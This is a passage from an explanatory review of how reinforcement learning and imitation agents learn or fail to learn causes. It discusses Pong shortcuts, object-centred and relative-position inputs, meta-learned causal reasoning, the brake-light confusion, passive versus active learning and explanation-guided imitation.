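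The case for a shortcut is much stronger in Pong. Holding the opponent still changes no colours and adds no objects, and training on the changed version shows that it is playable. SCoBots work with coordinates rather than pixels, so unfamiliar pixels cannot explain their failure when the opponent disappears. Their decision trees show that they use the opponent's paddle, and removing it from their inputs fixed the problem. The evidence is less direct for the deep networks, whose rules nobody can read, but they failed the same tests.

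Few of the other games have been examined as thoroughly. *JAXtari* (2026), which introduces a faster version of the Atari games that is easier to modify, similarly argues that other research on robustness often measures or improves an agent's ability to cope with changes without isolating which assumptions the agent has learned.

### Agents that start from objects

An agent that receives a list of objects does not have to identify them from pixels, so it cannot mistake a cloud for an enemy, and a change of colour need not affect it. Blüml and colleagues therefore also tested several kinds of object-centred agent, all trained with PPO.

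Object-centred agents generally did better. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any agent in the study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Simpler methods also helped in some games. One agent saw masks showing where the objects were instead of the normal picture. It still scored 96 in Boxing when its boxer turned red, while ordinary PPO fell from 99 to −1, and it scored 12 in Pong with the stationary opponent. But object-centred agents also usually lost much of their performance when a change affected how a game worked rather than how it looked.

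An agent given a list of objects still has to learn which of them matter. The first SCoBots had the positions of the ball and both paddles but still relied on the wrong object, the opponent's paddle. They improved only after a person who knew about the shortcut removed the opponent from the list.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, changed how the agent receives the positions. Most object-centred agents get each object's position on the screen. In the new method, they get its position relative to an anchor, usually the player's own character:

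relative position = object's position − anchor's position

If the player is in column 0 and a prize is in column 5, the prize's relative position is 5. It is also 5 if the player is in column 4 and the prize is in column 9. An agent that uses relative positions has to learn only once that it should go right, instead of learning it separately for each pair of screen positions.

The researchers trained agents on 13 Atari games with five random seeds each, then tested them on HackAtari variations. Agents built on a transformer, a type of network suited to processing sets of objects, lost 30% of their score on the variations when given screen positions, but only 4% when given relative positions. Relative positions also raised their typical score on the original games from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1. An agent that learned from pixels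 scored 0.69.

This is the best result so far for a change in an agent's inputs, but the 4% is not directly comparable with the 20% for SCoBots, because Derstroff and colleagues used different games and training runs and measured scores relative to the lowest possible score instead of random play.

Relative positions also prevent only some kinds of shortcut. They stay the same when the whole scene moves, so an agent cannot tie its behaviour to a particular place on the screen. But the agent can still learn the Pong shortcut. If b, e and p are the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's own paddle, the agent receives b − p and e − p. Since e is almost always close to b, moving until e − p is zero works nearly as well as moving until b − p is zero.

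The designers also have to choose the anchor, and in an additional test game the method helped only when the anchor was relevant to the agent's decisions. Part of the improvement therefore comes from human knowledge about what matters in a game.

### A causal model of Pong

An agent with a correct causal model of Pong would know that the opponent's paddle follows the ball and does not affect where the ball is going. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) introduces COMET, a program to extract such models from games.

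COMET starts with a recording of someone playing. It first looks for the memory cells that determine each object's position. In Pong, it might find that the ball's height is the number in one cell minus 14. It then searches for a simple formula that predicts how this number changes at each step, such as adding the number in a second cell. If the formula contains a new cell, COMET looks for a formula for that one too, and continues until it has one for every cell it needs. Finally, a language model labels the cells, for example identifying the second one as the ball's vertical speed.

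Dillies and colleagues applied COMET to Pong and Freeway, using one recorded game of about 8,000 steps for each. The resulting models were mostly correct. But the researchers did not train an agent with either model, so their claim that such models reduce the danger of shortcuts is untested, and there are no scores to compare with those of SCoBots or ordinary networks. COMET also needs access to the game's memory, which an agent normally does not have.

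COMET itself produced an incorrect formula for the opponent's paddle in Pong. The paddle actually moves according to its position relative to the ball, going down when the ball is below it. COMET's formula instead moves the paddle at the ball's vertical speed, because the two speeds were the same in the vast majority of the recorded steps and this formula was simpler. In Freeway, COMET's formula for a car's movement included a memory cell that has no effect on the car. The cell had kept the same value throughout play, so its irrelevance could not be detected from the recording.

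Dillies and colleagues found the Freeway error by changing the cell themselves and seeing that the car's speed stayed the same. They suggest letting COMET make such interventions too. In Pong, it could change the ball's speed and check whether the rule for the paddle's movement changes directly.

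## Agents trained to run experiments

An agent that knew how to run tests like those Dillies and colleagues suggest for COMET could correct its own mistakes about causes. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent little incentive to learn this skill. The agent plays the same game millions of times, so it needs a good policy for that game but not a method for investigating new games.

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent across many varied tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one within a single episode. In the slower outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many thousands of episodes. In the faster inner loop, the network infers the current task from what has happened since the episode began, while its weights stay fixed.

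The inner loop relies on memory. Many of these agents use an LSTM, a network that carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them as new information arrives. The network's input usually includes the agent's last action and reward. Suppose the agent faces two slot machines whose payout rates change every episode. Always playing the same machine is unreliable, but the agent can do well by trying both and staying with the one that pays more. The outer loop favours weights that produce this behaviour. Researchers can then freeze the weights and check whether the agent still adapts to machines it has never played.

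### Five variables and a quiz

Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent could learn causal reasoning in this way if nobody gave it any rules about causation. Every episode had a new causal graph with five variables. Each variable's value was

X_i = Σ_j w_ji X_j + ε_i

where the X_j are its direct causes, each weight w_ji is 1 or −1, and ε_i is a little random noise. With five variables there are ten possible links, each of which can be positive, negative or absent, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 graphs. The agent could see only four of the variables. The fifth had no causes of its own but could affect several of the others, which made it a potential hidden confounder.

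Each episode lasted five steps. In each of the first four, the agent picked a visible variable, and the environment set it to 5 and showed the resulting values of the others. In the last step, the quiz, the environment set a random visible variable to −5 and told the agent which one. The agent then chose a variable and received its value as the reward. Because the agent had only seen variables set to 5 in the earlier steps, it could not answer by repeating what it had seen.

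Choosing at random in the quiz earns −1.25 on average, since one of the four variables is at −5 and the others average 0. An agent that only learns to avoid the variable at −5 earns 0 on average. To do better, it has to predict which variables the change will push up.

For the test, Dasgupta and colleagues set aside 12 random graphs and every relabeled version of them, 408 graphs in total. They trained eight copies of each agent, froze the weights, and tested every copy on all 408 graphs with each of the four possible quiz questions.

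### A player that knows every correlation

The agents in the first experiment could not intervene. When an agent picked a variable, it saw a case in which that variable happened to equal 5. This is like searching hospital records for a patient with unusually high blood pressure, which doesn't change anyone's blood pressure.

Dasgupta and colleagues compared this agent with a program they called the Optimal Associative Baseline, which was given the exact probability of every combination of values. In the quiz, the program picked the variable with the highest average among cases in which the quiz variable happened to be −5. The probabilities determine every correlation, so more data could not improve the program's play, and an agent that beats it must be doing more than learning correlations.

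An invented graph shows where the program goes wrong. Apart from noise, B = A, C = −A and D = A − B − C. Suppose the environment sets B to −5 in the quiz. If B had come out as −5 on its own, the best guess would be that half of this came from A and half from B's own noise. But when the environment sets B, its value gives no information about A.

| Variable | Average if B happens to be −5 | Average if the environment sets B to −5 |
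|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | 0 |
| C | 2.5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 |

The associative program picks C and earns about 0. A player that understands interventions picks D and earns about 5.

The trained agent earned significantly more than the program (p = 0.00006). Its advantage came entirely from quizzes in which the variable at −5 had at least one direct cause. The theory predicts this, because setting a variable that has no causes removes no arrows from the graph, so observing its value and setting it give the same answer.

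The agent had therefore learned to draw causal conclusions from observations. This is consistent with the proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that observations alone almost never determine the effects of interventions, because the agent could also use what it had learned in training. Every graph in training had followed the same kind of equation, so the agent could assume that new graphs did too.

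### What interventions added

In the second experiment, the agents could actually set variables. Overall, they did only marginally better than the agents that looked up cases, and the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But the difference was clear when the quiz variable shared the hidden cause with another variable (p = 0.00001).

Interventions should matter in these cases, because an agent generally cannot distinguish a real effect from hidden confounding by observation alone. In the other quizzes, observations were enough to find the answer, which explains why the overall difference was so small.

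Agents that chose their own interventions also did significantly better than agents whose interventions were random. Dasgupta and colleagues interpret this as learning to design good experiments. But simply never repeating a test would explain much of the advantage, because four random picks from four variables cover all of them only about 9% of the time (24 of 256 possible sequences).

In the last experiment, agents answered a hindsight question about which variable would have been highest in the previous step if the environment had made the quiz intervention then, with the same random noise. For example, D might normally be −B. If the agent sets B to 5 and sees that D is −4.9, the noise must have added 0.1, so D would have been 5.1 if B had been −5. Agents trained on such questions earned more reward than agents trained on the ordinary quiz (p = 0.00002), but only when several variables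 tied for the highest expected value, so that the noise determined which was highest. Unlike Schulte and Poupart's hockey player, who could not answer a hindsight question from a record of actions and rewards, Dasgupta and colleagues' agent could answer one because it saw all the variables except one and the noise worked in the same way in every graph.

### What the designers supplied

Dasgupta and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their work is the first direct demonstration that causal reasoning can arise from model-free reinforcement learning, in which the agent has no built-in model of its environment. The agents' choices support the claim that causal reasoning can arise this way, but they do not show that the network internally carries out anything like Pearl's formal rules.

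The designers also made the task unusually suitable for learning to experiment:

- Every action in the information phase was a clean intervention on one variable, and the agent did not have to work out what the variables were.
- The graphs were small, and the test graphs used the same equations as the training graphs.
- The graph changed every episode, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one.
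- Tests cost nothing, and the quiz reward depended on having learned the graph.

Most environments lack at least one of these conditions.

### Working out how to intervene

A robot can flip a light switch only by moving its own parts, and it has to discover which movements do so. Lansdell (2020) used meta-reinforcement learning to study this problem in *Towards Intervention-Centric Causal Reasoning in Learning Agents*.

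Lansdell began with an easier task, in which three variables switch on and off. In some episodes they form a chain, where the first variable activates the second and the second activates the third. In others, the first variable activates the second after one step and the third after two. If the second variable never comes on by itself, the two systems produce identical patterns, so an agent that only watches cannot tell them apart. But an agent that switches on the second variable can see whether the third follows. Agents that could do this, or could see when something outside the system had switched a variable on, learned to identify the system within a few thousand trials.

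The harder task was an "escape room", a grid of five by five cells with buttons on three sides and a door on the fourth. Only one button opened the door, and the correct button changed from trial to trial. For 20 steps, the agent watched a white object bounce between the buttons and occasionally open the door. It then had 10 steps, too few to try each button, to steer a grey object to the correct button and on to the door, which stayed open for only five steps. The agent learned to do this on a high proportion of trials, but only after about 200,000 trials.

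The agent could not copy the white object's movements exactly, because the white object could move diagonally and the grey one could not. Lansdell takes this as evidence that the agent had learned a relationship in the environment and then found its own way to exploit it. However, something on the screen also turned red when the white object was beside the correct button. An agent could have learned to remember where the red appeared and go there, without connecting the button to the door. A test in which the red sometimes appeared beside the wrong button would have distinguished between these explanations.

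### Running experiments without using the results

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a video game in which the player dips stones into potions, which can change the stones' size, colour, shape and value, and then drops the stones into a cauldron to collect points. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Each one-minute round provides three stones and twelve potions. Each potion works only once, so every experiment uses one up.

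The effects of the potions make up a "chemistry", which stays the same for the ten rounds of an episode and then changes. There are 167,424 possible chemistries, but some rules hold in all of them. For example, the red and green potions always have opposite effects. An agent that learned these rules in training could work out a new chemistry from a few tests.

The researchers tested two agents, one using IMPALA and the other using VMPO, an on-policy algorithm, with a transformer network. They also trained the VMPO agent on a symbolic version of the game, which lists the stones and potions instead of showing them and does not require the player to move around. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes.

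| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer, which has to infer the chemistry | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Program that uses potions at random until a stone is worth 15 | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The ideal observer, which has to discover the chemistry, scores only four points less than the program that knows it from the start. Knowing the chemistry nearly doubles the score, but the trained agents did about as well as a program that ignores it.

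Wang and colleagues then looked for the step that had failed, and found that VMPO gathered evidence about the chemistry but did not learn from it. VMPO did no better in the symbolic version, so vision and movement were not the problem. It came close to the ideal observer in that version when the researchers told it the chemistry, so planning was not the problem either. It also used enough potions that an ideal observer watching the results could have worked out most of the chemistry. But while the ideal observer used fewer potions in the last round than in the first, VMPO did not, and its choices gave no sign that it knew which potions were opposites.

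Agents did much better when Wang and colleagues also trained the network to report how many stones and potions of each kind were present. In the symbolic version, agents with such extra tasks scored close to the ideal observer, without extra information during the test. The stones and potions were already in the agent's input, so the problem was probably its state representation. Reward alone had not led the network to keep the information in a form it could use. One possible reason is that random dipping already earns half of the ideal score. An agent that has learned to dip at random gains little from a vague idea of the chemistry, whereas in Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz an agent without causal knowledge earned about zero.

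### Children and agents at the same machine

Psychologists often test children's causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right objects, called blickets, are on top of it. One blicket is enough under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires two at once. A belief about which kind of rule to expect is an overhypothesis, a general idea about how causes work that narrows down what to test on a new machine.

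In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five played with such a machine on a screen. Two of the three objects were blickets. Some children had first watched demonstrations of both rules, while the rest had watched demonstrations that left the rule unclear. Of the children shown both rules, 71% gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32% of the others.

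An ideal program needed about 3.5 tests on average and always found the answer. The children averaged between 9 and 15 tests, depending on the group, and many still missed a test they needed. But they also checked possibilities that the program ignored. About two thirds tried the same objects in a different order, and roughly one in six tested the machine with nothing on it.

In *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested reinforcement learning agents, including agents trained with PPO, on a symbolic version of the task. In each episode, the agents could test combinations of objects for as long as they liked before starting a quiz. They earned a point for each blicket they identified and lost one for each object they mislabelled. Agents with an LSTM did well on machines they had trained on. On new combinations of rule and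 blickets, they could soon tell whether the rule was disjunctive or conjunctive, but not which objects were blickets.

Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the agents had mostly memorised the training machines, and add that there may have been too few machines for them to learn anything more general. With two blickets among three objects and two possible rules, there are only six machines. In one test, the agents trained on four and faced the other two. Dasgupta and colleagues trained their agents on more than 58,000 graphs. Memorising four machines is probably easier than learning to investigate new ones, so the failure may be due more to the training set than to reinforcement learning. However, agents' results in Alchemy show that a varied training set is not enough by itself.

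The agents also tended to start the quiz too early. Other networks trained on recordings of the agents' play scored at most 0.74 out of 3, compared with 2.37 for networks trained on recordings of random play with at least 15 tests before the quiz.

The comparison between children and agents is inexact because children bring years of experience with objects and machines, while the agents had up to 120,000 episodes of practice with this one task. The children also had to move objects one at a time, whereas the agents could place several at once. Still, the results show that the children could use a few demonstrations to guide their tests on a new machine, which the agents had not learned to do. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports a different difficulty for agents built on language models, which reliably infer disjunctive rules but fail on conjunctive ones.

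### Rewarding an agent for exposing errors

Another approach is to give an agent an explicit causal model and reward it for finding the model's errors. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, tried this in a small grid world. The agent has to eat food to stay healthy and can collect keys to open chests. In two of the three maps, the food and keys are arranged so that the agent usually has a key by the time it eats. A causal model fitted to its experience then includes having a key as a cause of better health.

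More experience of the same kind does not correct the model, because the display sometimes shows food where there is none. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the correct model, which predicts health from food alone, is wrong 10% of the time, and the false model, which also requires a key, is wrong only when the agent eats without one. If this happens at 1% of meals, the false model fits the data better, however many meals the agent records. If the agent instead ate without a key half the time, the false model would be wrong 50% of the time and the correct one still only 10%.

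Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph as the one whose worst case is least bad:

G* = argmin_G max_π L_π(G)

Here L_π(G) is the prediction error of graph G on data from policy π. The definition resembles minimax regret, except that the search is for policies that expose a bad model instead of levels that expose a bad policy.

Their most successful method works as follows:

1. Let the agent act at random, and record features such as its health, its keys and whether it has touched food.
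2. Fit a causal model that predicts each feature from the features one step earlier, using as few links as possible.
3. Replace the game's reward with the model's squared prediction error, Σ_i (f_i − f̂_i)², where f_i is the actual value of a feature and f̂_i is the prediction.
4. Train the agent with PPO to maximise this new reward, keeping the model fixed in the meantime.
5. Add the agent's new experience to the records and return to step 2.

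An agent with this reward learns to open a chest, which uses up its key, and then eat. Its health improves without the key, so the model has to drop the link from keys to health.

Volodin and colleagues also tried a method that tests one causal link at a time. To test whether keys improve health, it rewards the agent for having many keys but poor health. A third method rewards the agent for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing the others as little as possible.

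Random play was enough to find the correct graph in the map with randomly placed items. In the other two maps, agents that played randomly or trained on the game's own reward found it very rarely, if ever, but agents trained on the new rewards found it more often. Rewarding prediction error worked best on the fixed map, because the other methods first had to pick the right link or feature to test.

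A similar reward might have exposed COMET's error about the paddle in Pong. But Volodin and colleagues designed the features by hand, and they measured whether the graph was correct, not whether the agent played better. The approach also needs a list of links to test, which an agent doesn't have when its shortcut is inside a neural network.

### When an experiment is worth its cost

Volodin and colleagues had to replace the game's reward because it gave the agent no reason to eat without a key. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this reflects a general difference between reinforcement learning and causal learning. A reinforcement learning agent learns about its environment only to collect more reward later, whereas causal learning aims to find out how the world works, and its practical benefits are indirect and often come much later.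 On this view, an agent that already has a reliable source of reward has no reason to experiment further.

For example, if an agent earned reward for lighting up the blicket machine, its best policy would be to put all three objects on it every time, as Kosoy and colleagues point out. This works under either rule, so the agent would never need to find out which objects were blickets. The children first lit up the machine in less than 30 seconds on average, but they kept testing it for around three minutes in total.

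Yiu and colleagues also cite studies in which researchers tied a ribbon from a mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months learned to kick, but they alternated between kicking and keeping still. This moved the mobile less than constant kicking would have, but it showed how much of the movement they caused.

The argument is right about agents that train on one unchanging task, but reward maximisers do not always stop experimenting. Suppose a test costs c points and the information gained is worth g points on each of n later attempts. A reward maximiser should run the test whenever

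n × g > c

If the test loses the agent 2 points and improves each later attempt by half a point, the agent recovers the loss after four attempts. Dasgupta and colleagues' agents made four interventions that earned nothing, because the quiz made them worthwhile. Experiments were also worthwhile in Alchemy, but the agents did not learn to benefit from them. So an agent may fail to experiment usefully because it has no incentive or because training has not taught it how to use the results, and a different reward addresses only the first problem.

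Designers can supply an incentive by adding an internal reward for exploring. Rewards for novelty or surprise are prone to the well-known "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching random static because it can never predict what comes next. The prediction-error reward that Volodin and colleagues used could have the same problem in a more random environment.

Yiu and colleagues favour empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. It is the mutual information between actions A and outcomes O:

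I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. A dimmer with eight equally used brightness levels scores 3 bits, and an ordinary light switch scores 1. A dial that picks one of eight levels at random scores 0, because knowing how it was turned doesn't help predict the level. An agent with this reward would earn nothing for watching television static, since its actions do not affect the static.

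Yiu and colleagues claim that a more accurate causal model necessarily increases empowerment, and that greater empowerment leads to a more accurate model. The first claim is too strong if empowerment means what an agent can actually do, because learning that the moon causes the tides gives nobody control over them. Yiu and colleagues accommodate such cases by allowing imagined interventions, but a reward based on an agent's own actions would not encourage the agent to learn about the moon.

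To test whether people prefer this kind of control, they showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. The first always produced stars of the same size, the second produced stars of random sizes, and on the third, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. When asked which machine they would keep for making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the third.

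In a second study, with 66 other children and 60 adults, each machine let the user control either the size or the brightness of a star while the other varied at random. When asked to make an extra-large star, 45% of the children chose the correct one of eight slots, and 42% did when asked for an extra-bright star. Many of the children had therefore worked out which feature they could control and ignored the other, the kind of distinction that agents that rely on shortcuts fail to make.

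The evidence that children seek control for its own sake is weaker. When Yiu and colleagues asked children which of the three machines they would keep to play with, the choices split almost evenly, although a preference unrelated to any goal should be easiest to see in play. The study also included no reinforcement learning agents, so it does not show that rewarding empowerment would stop an agent from learning shortcuts.

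## What can be learned by watching others act

A passive learner cannot run its own experiments, so what it can learn about causes depends on what its recordings contain and how it uses them.

The simplest way to use recordings of an expert is behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. A network learns to predict what the expert did at each moment from what the expert saw. It never receives a reward. When the network acts by itself, it does whatever it predicts the expert would do.

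### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but only the one that cannot see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, which treats an effect of braking as its cause.

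An invented example shows why training favours this mistake. Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, and the driver brakes ten times for 50 frames each. In every frame, the light shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 99.8% accurate. A network that brakes for pedestrians but starts and stops three frames late makes 60 errors. It predicts the recording less well, but it would stop for a pedestrian, whereas a car that follows the light would never start braking because the light would never come on.

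The previous frame is a confounder here. The driver was already braking in that frame, which switched the light on, and the pedestrian who was in the road then is probably still there, so the driver will probably keep braking. Once the network is driving, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates what the expert would do.

The imitator sees everything the driver saw, and it goes wrong because it also sees something irrelevant. In the doctors' records, by contrast, the problem was a hidden factor that influenced the treatment. Reinforcement learning would discourage the brake-light rule, since a car that never brakes crashes and loses reward.

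De Haan and colleagues tested the idea in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. They showed some imitators the expert's previous action, which in Atari appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. These imitators either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves in new recordings more accurately but played worse.

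Dequan Wang and colleagues ran driving experiments in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with two versions of a network. The versions differed only in whether they received the car's past positions as input.

| Measure | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
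| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that predicted better drove worse, as the brake-light example suggests. But the number of collisions varied a lot, and the comparison doesn't show which part of the car's history made the network drive worse.

### Finding the right causes with a few tests

More analysis of the recordings might not have helped. One standard method for finding causes in recorded data checks whether each feature still helps predict the action once the previous step is known. In MountainCar, the two true causes added only 0.013 and 0.019 bits of information, less than the 0.027 bits added by the irrelevant feature. The game is deterministic, so the previous state and action already determine the current state, which then adds almost no information.

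De Haan and colleagues therefore combined imitation with a small number of tests. If an observation has n features, each of which may or may not influence the expert, there are 2^n possible causal graphs. They trained one network to imitate the expert under all of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here X is the observation and G is a list of ones and zeros that shows which features the network may use. Multiplying the two hides the other features. G changes at random during training, so the network learns to act with any set of features.

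To find the right set, one method lets the network act with different sets of features and records the total reward for each attempt. It uses a linear formula to estimate how much each feature helps, so it doesn't have to try every set, and 30 features would give over a billion sets. This method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of attempts. In Pong and one other Atari game, it removed the disadvantage of seeing the previous action.

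The other method asks the expert what to do in situations where relying on different features would lead to different actions, such as when a pedestrian is in the road but the brake light is off. In MountainCar and Hopper, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about the situations an imitator gets into. To do similarly well, DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suggest this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning reward.

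Both methods work best if each feature is separate. Mixing MountainCar's features together lowered the score from −137 to −145 for the method that uses reward and from −140 to −165 for the one that uses expert answers. For Atari, the researchers first had to train another network to turn the images into 30 or 50 features, which itself reduced performance somewhat.

Later methods need less help from the expert or the environment, but they rely on other knowledge. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) addresses the common case where an imitator copies the previous action. It needs no interaction during training, because the researchers know in advance which information is misleading. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead rely on being able to choose a system's starting state.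 Their method hides misleading features without querying the expert, and they proved that under certain assumptions it never hides a true cause. They tested it on two simple control tasks.

### Two agents with the same experience

A passive learner can also use recorded rewards to estimate the value of each action, as DQN does. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) examined what such a learner loses by not acting. Their design follows a 1963 experiment in which the psychologists Held and Hein coupled the movements of two young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled where they went developed adequate vision.

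In the "tandem" version, two agents trained with Double DQN, an improved form of DQN. The active agent played an Atari game for up to 200 million steps, while the passive agent did not play. Both learned from the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order, and their networks differed only in their random starting weights. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn to play adequately, although the same data were sufficient for the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75% of states on average.

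Ostrovski and colleagues also tested a passive agent that was already trained at the start. They trained one agent, copied its weights to a second one, and then stopped training the original while the copy learned from the original's play. The copy started out playing just as well, but its performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The same data are more useful to the active agent that collected them than to a passive agent, because they contain corrections of the active agent's own errors. A passive agent cannot discover its own mistakes. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10 points and another is worth 5, but a network wrongly values the second at 11. An active agent will try the second action, get 5 points and correct its estimate. A passive agent depends on someone else trying it. If the active agent already values that action correctly, the recording will contain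 very few examples of it, and the passive agent may still value it at 11 when it comes to play.

Several results support this account. The gap narrowed when the active agent took more random actions, but not when sticky actions made the game itself more random, since that doesn't lead the agent to choose new actions. The gap was much smaller when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. More training on the active agent's data made the passive agent worse.

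The network matters too, because it generalises from common actions to rare ones and may get the rare ones wrong. A table with a separate entry for every state and action would not have this problem, given enough data. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network, it played about as well as the active agent.

Another possible cause of the performance gap was the Bellman equation, which builds estimates from other estimates and can spread errors. Ostrovski and colleagues tested this by letting the passive agent use the active agent's estimates in its updates. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with the active agent, but the gap shrank only slightly. They conclude that building on other estimates amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it.

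The gap therefore comes from data coverage, as the passive agent had too little evidence about the actions it would later choose. There was no hidden confounder, because both agents saw the same kind of observations. A more varied dataset might supply the missing evidence, and in these experiments a larger memory did slow the passive agent's decline.

### Learning how to experiment from recordings

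The passive agents discussed so far had to learn everything they needed from recordings. An agent that can act after its training can instead learn from recordings how to find out what it needs to know. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares this to becoming a scientist by reading about earlier experiments.

Their first task resembles Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz and also uses a new five-variable causal graph in every episode. The agent has five steps in which to set variables, here called A to E, to 4 or −4. It then gets a target variable and has to choose an intervention that makes that variable's value as high as possible.

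The agent learned this task without practising it, by behavioural cloning from recordings of an expert program. The expert set each variable once and then used the results to choose the best intervention. The recordings covered 1,277 graph structures, and in none of them did D affect E, either directly or through other variables. D and E could still correlate through a common cause.

In the test, the strongest influence on E ran through D. Sometimes D was the best variable to set, and sometimes it was a step between the best variable and E. The agent could not have copied either solution from the recordings, but it still earned close to the maximum reward.

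Lampinen and colleagues checked whether any of four simpler rules could explain the agent's choices:

- Repeat the test that gave the target variable its highest value.
- Find the test that changed the target most, and reverse it if the target went down.
- Set the variable with the steepest statistical relationship to the target.
- Do the same after controlling for the other variables.

These rules often agree with the expert, so an agent that used one could earn some reward. But the agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of the rules.

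The agent did worse on new graph structures when the recordings were less varied. Its performance dropped when they covered 428 structures instead of 1,277, and was poor when they covered 195. This supports the idea that Kosoy and colleagues' agents had too few training machines.

Testing every variable once is a fixed routine, so success on this task is weak evidence that an agent can adapt its experiments. Lampinen and colleagues therefore tried a version with ten variables, of which only five were relevant in each episode. A cue showed which ones, and the expert tested only those. The agent learned to test exactly the right variables, even in combinations that never appeared in the recordings. However, it did not have to work out which variables might be relevant, because the cue identified them.

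The agent also had to be able to intervene during the test. When it could only watch the variables change by themselves, it did much worse, and worse still when it skipped the first phase. Passive training had taught it a method, but it needed its own experiments to apply the method to a new graph.

### Passive data are not always observational

Pearl argued that a system that learns only from observational data stays at the level of association. Lampinen and colleagues accept that passive learning has limits, but point out that data can be passive without being observational. Data are passive if the learner did not choose what happened, and observational if nobody intervened. The table gives an example of each combination.

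| | Someone intervened | Nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|
| The learner chooses what to examine | A researcher runs a drug trial | A researcher picks weather records to compare |
| The learner has no choice | A student reads the report of the trial | A student reads a fixed set of weather records |

Someone who reads the results of a trial can learn as much about causes from them as the person who ran it. Text on the internet includes many accounts of experiments and of people fixing faults by changing one thing at a time. A language model trained on such text learns passively, but some of its data come from experiments.

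But not every recorded intervention is a good experiment. The doctors' prescriptions, for example, were not. In Lampinen and colleagues' task, the expert's tests did not depend on anything hidden, and the expert based its final choice on results the imitator could also see.

If the expert had known the graph from the start and immediately made the best choice, the recordings would contain confident decisions with no visible reason for them, and the imitator would learn to guess confidently. Lampinen and colleagues cite Pedro Ortega and colleagues, who studied this problem and concluded that expert demonstrations alone are not generally enough to train an agent that adapts as the expert does.

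### When an explanation supplies the missing information

A harder task used images. The agent was in a room of objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, one of these features determined the reward, but the agent wasn't told which. Picking up an object that was unique in that feature earned a reward. At first the agent had a magic wand that could change an object's features. The agent could turn one of several identical circles into a square, pick it up, and learn from the reward whether shape mattered. In the final round, it had no wand and had to choose between objects that were each unique in a different feature.

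Imitators learned this task and handled new combinations of features. They also handled a harder version in which every test required changing one object and then picking up another, although the recordings never included more than two such tests in an episode. But they learned much better when they also had to predict sentences explaining what had happened, for example that the object was correct because of its unique shape.

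Explanations had an even larger effect when the recordings were completely ambiguous. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so three rules fitted equally well, as two did in CoinRun. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about one of these features later chose the object that was unique in that feature.

The agents learned three different rules from similar recordings, depending on the accompanying explanations. The explanations therefore determined which rule they learned, and the agents had not worked out the true cause from the confounded data. This is useful if the person writing the explanations knows the right answer, but consistently wrong explanations would presumably have taught a wrong rule just as effectively.

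Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example episodes in which only two of the three features ever mattered, and the model was tested on new episodes in which the third mattered. It could solve these only when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning.

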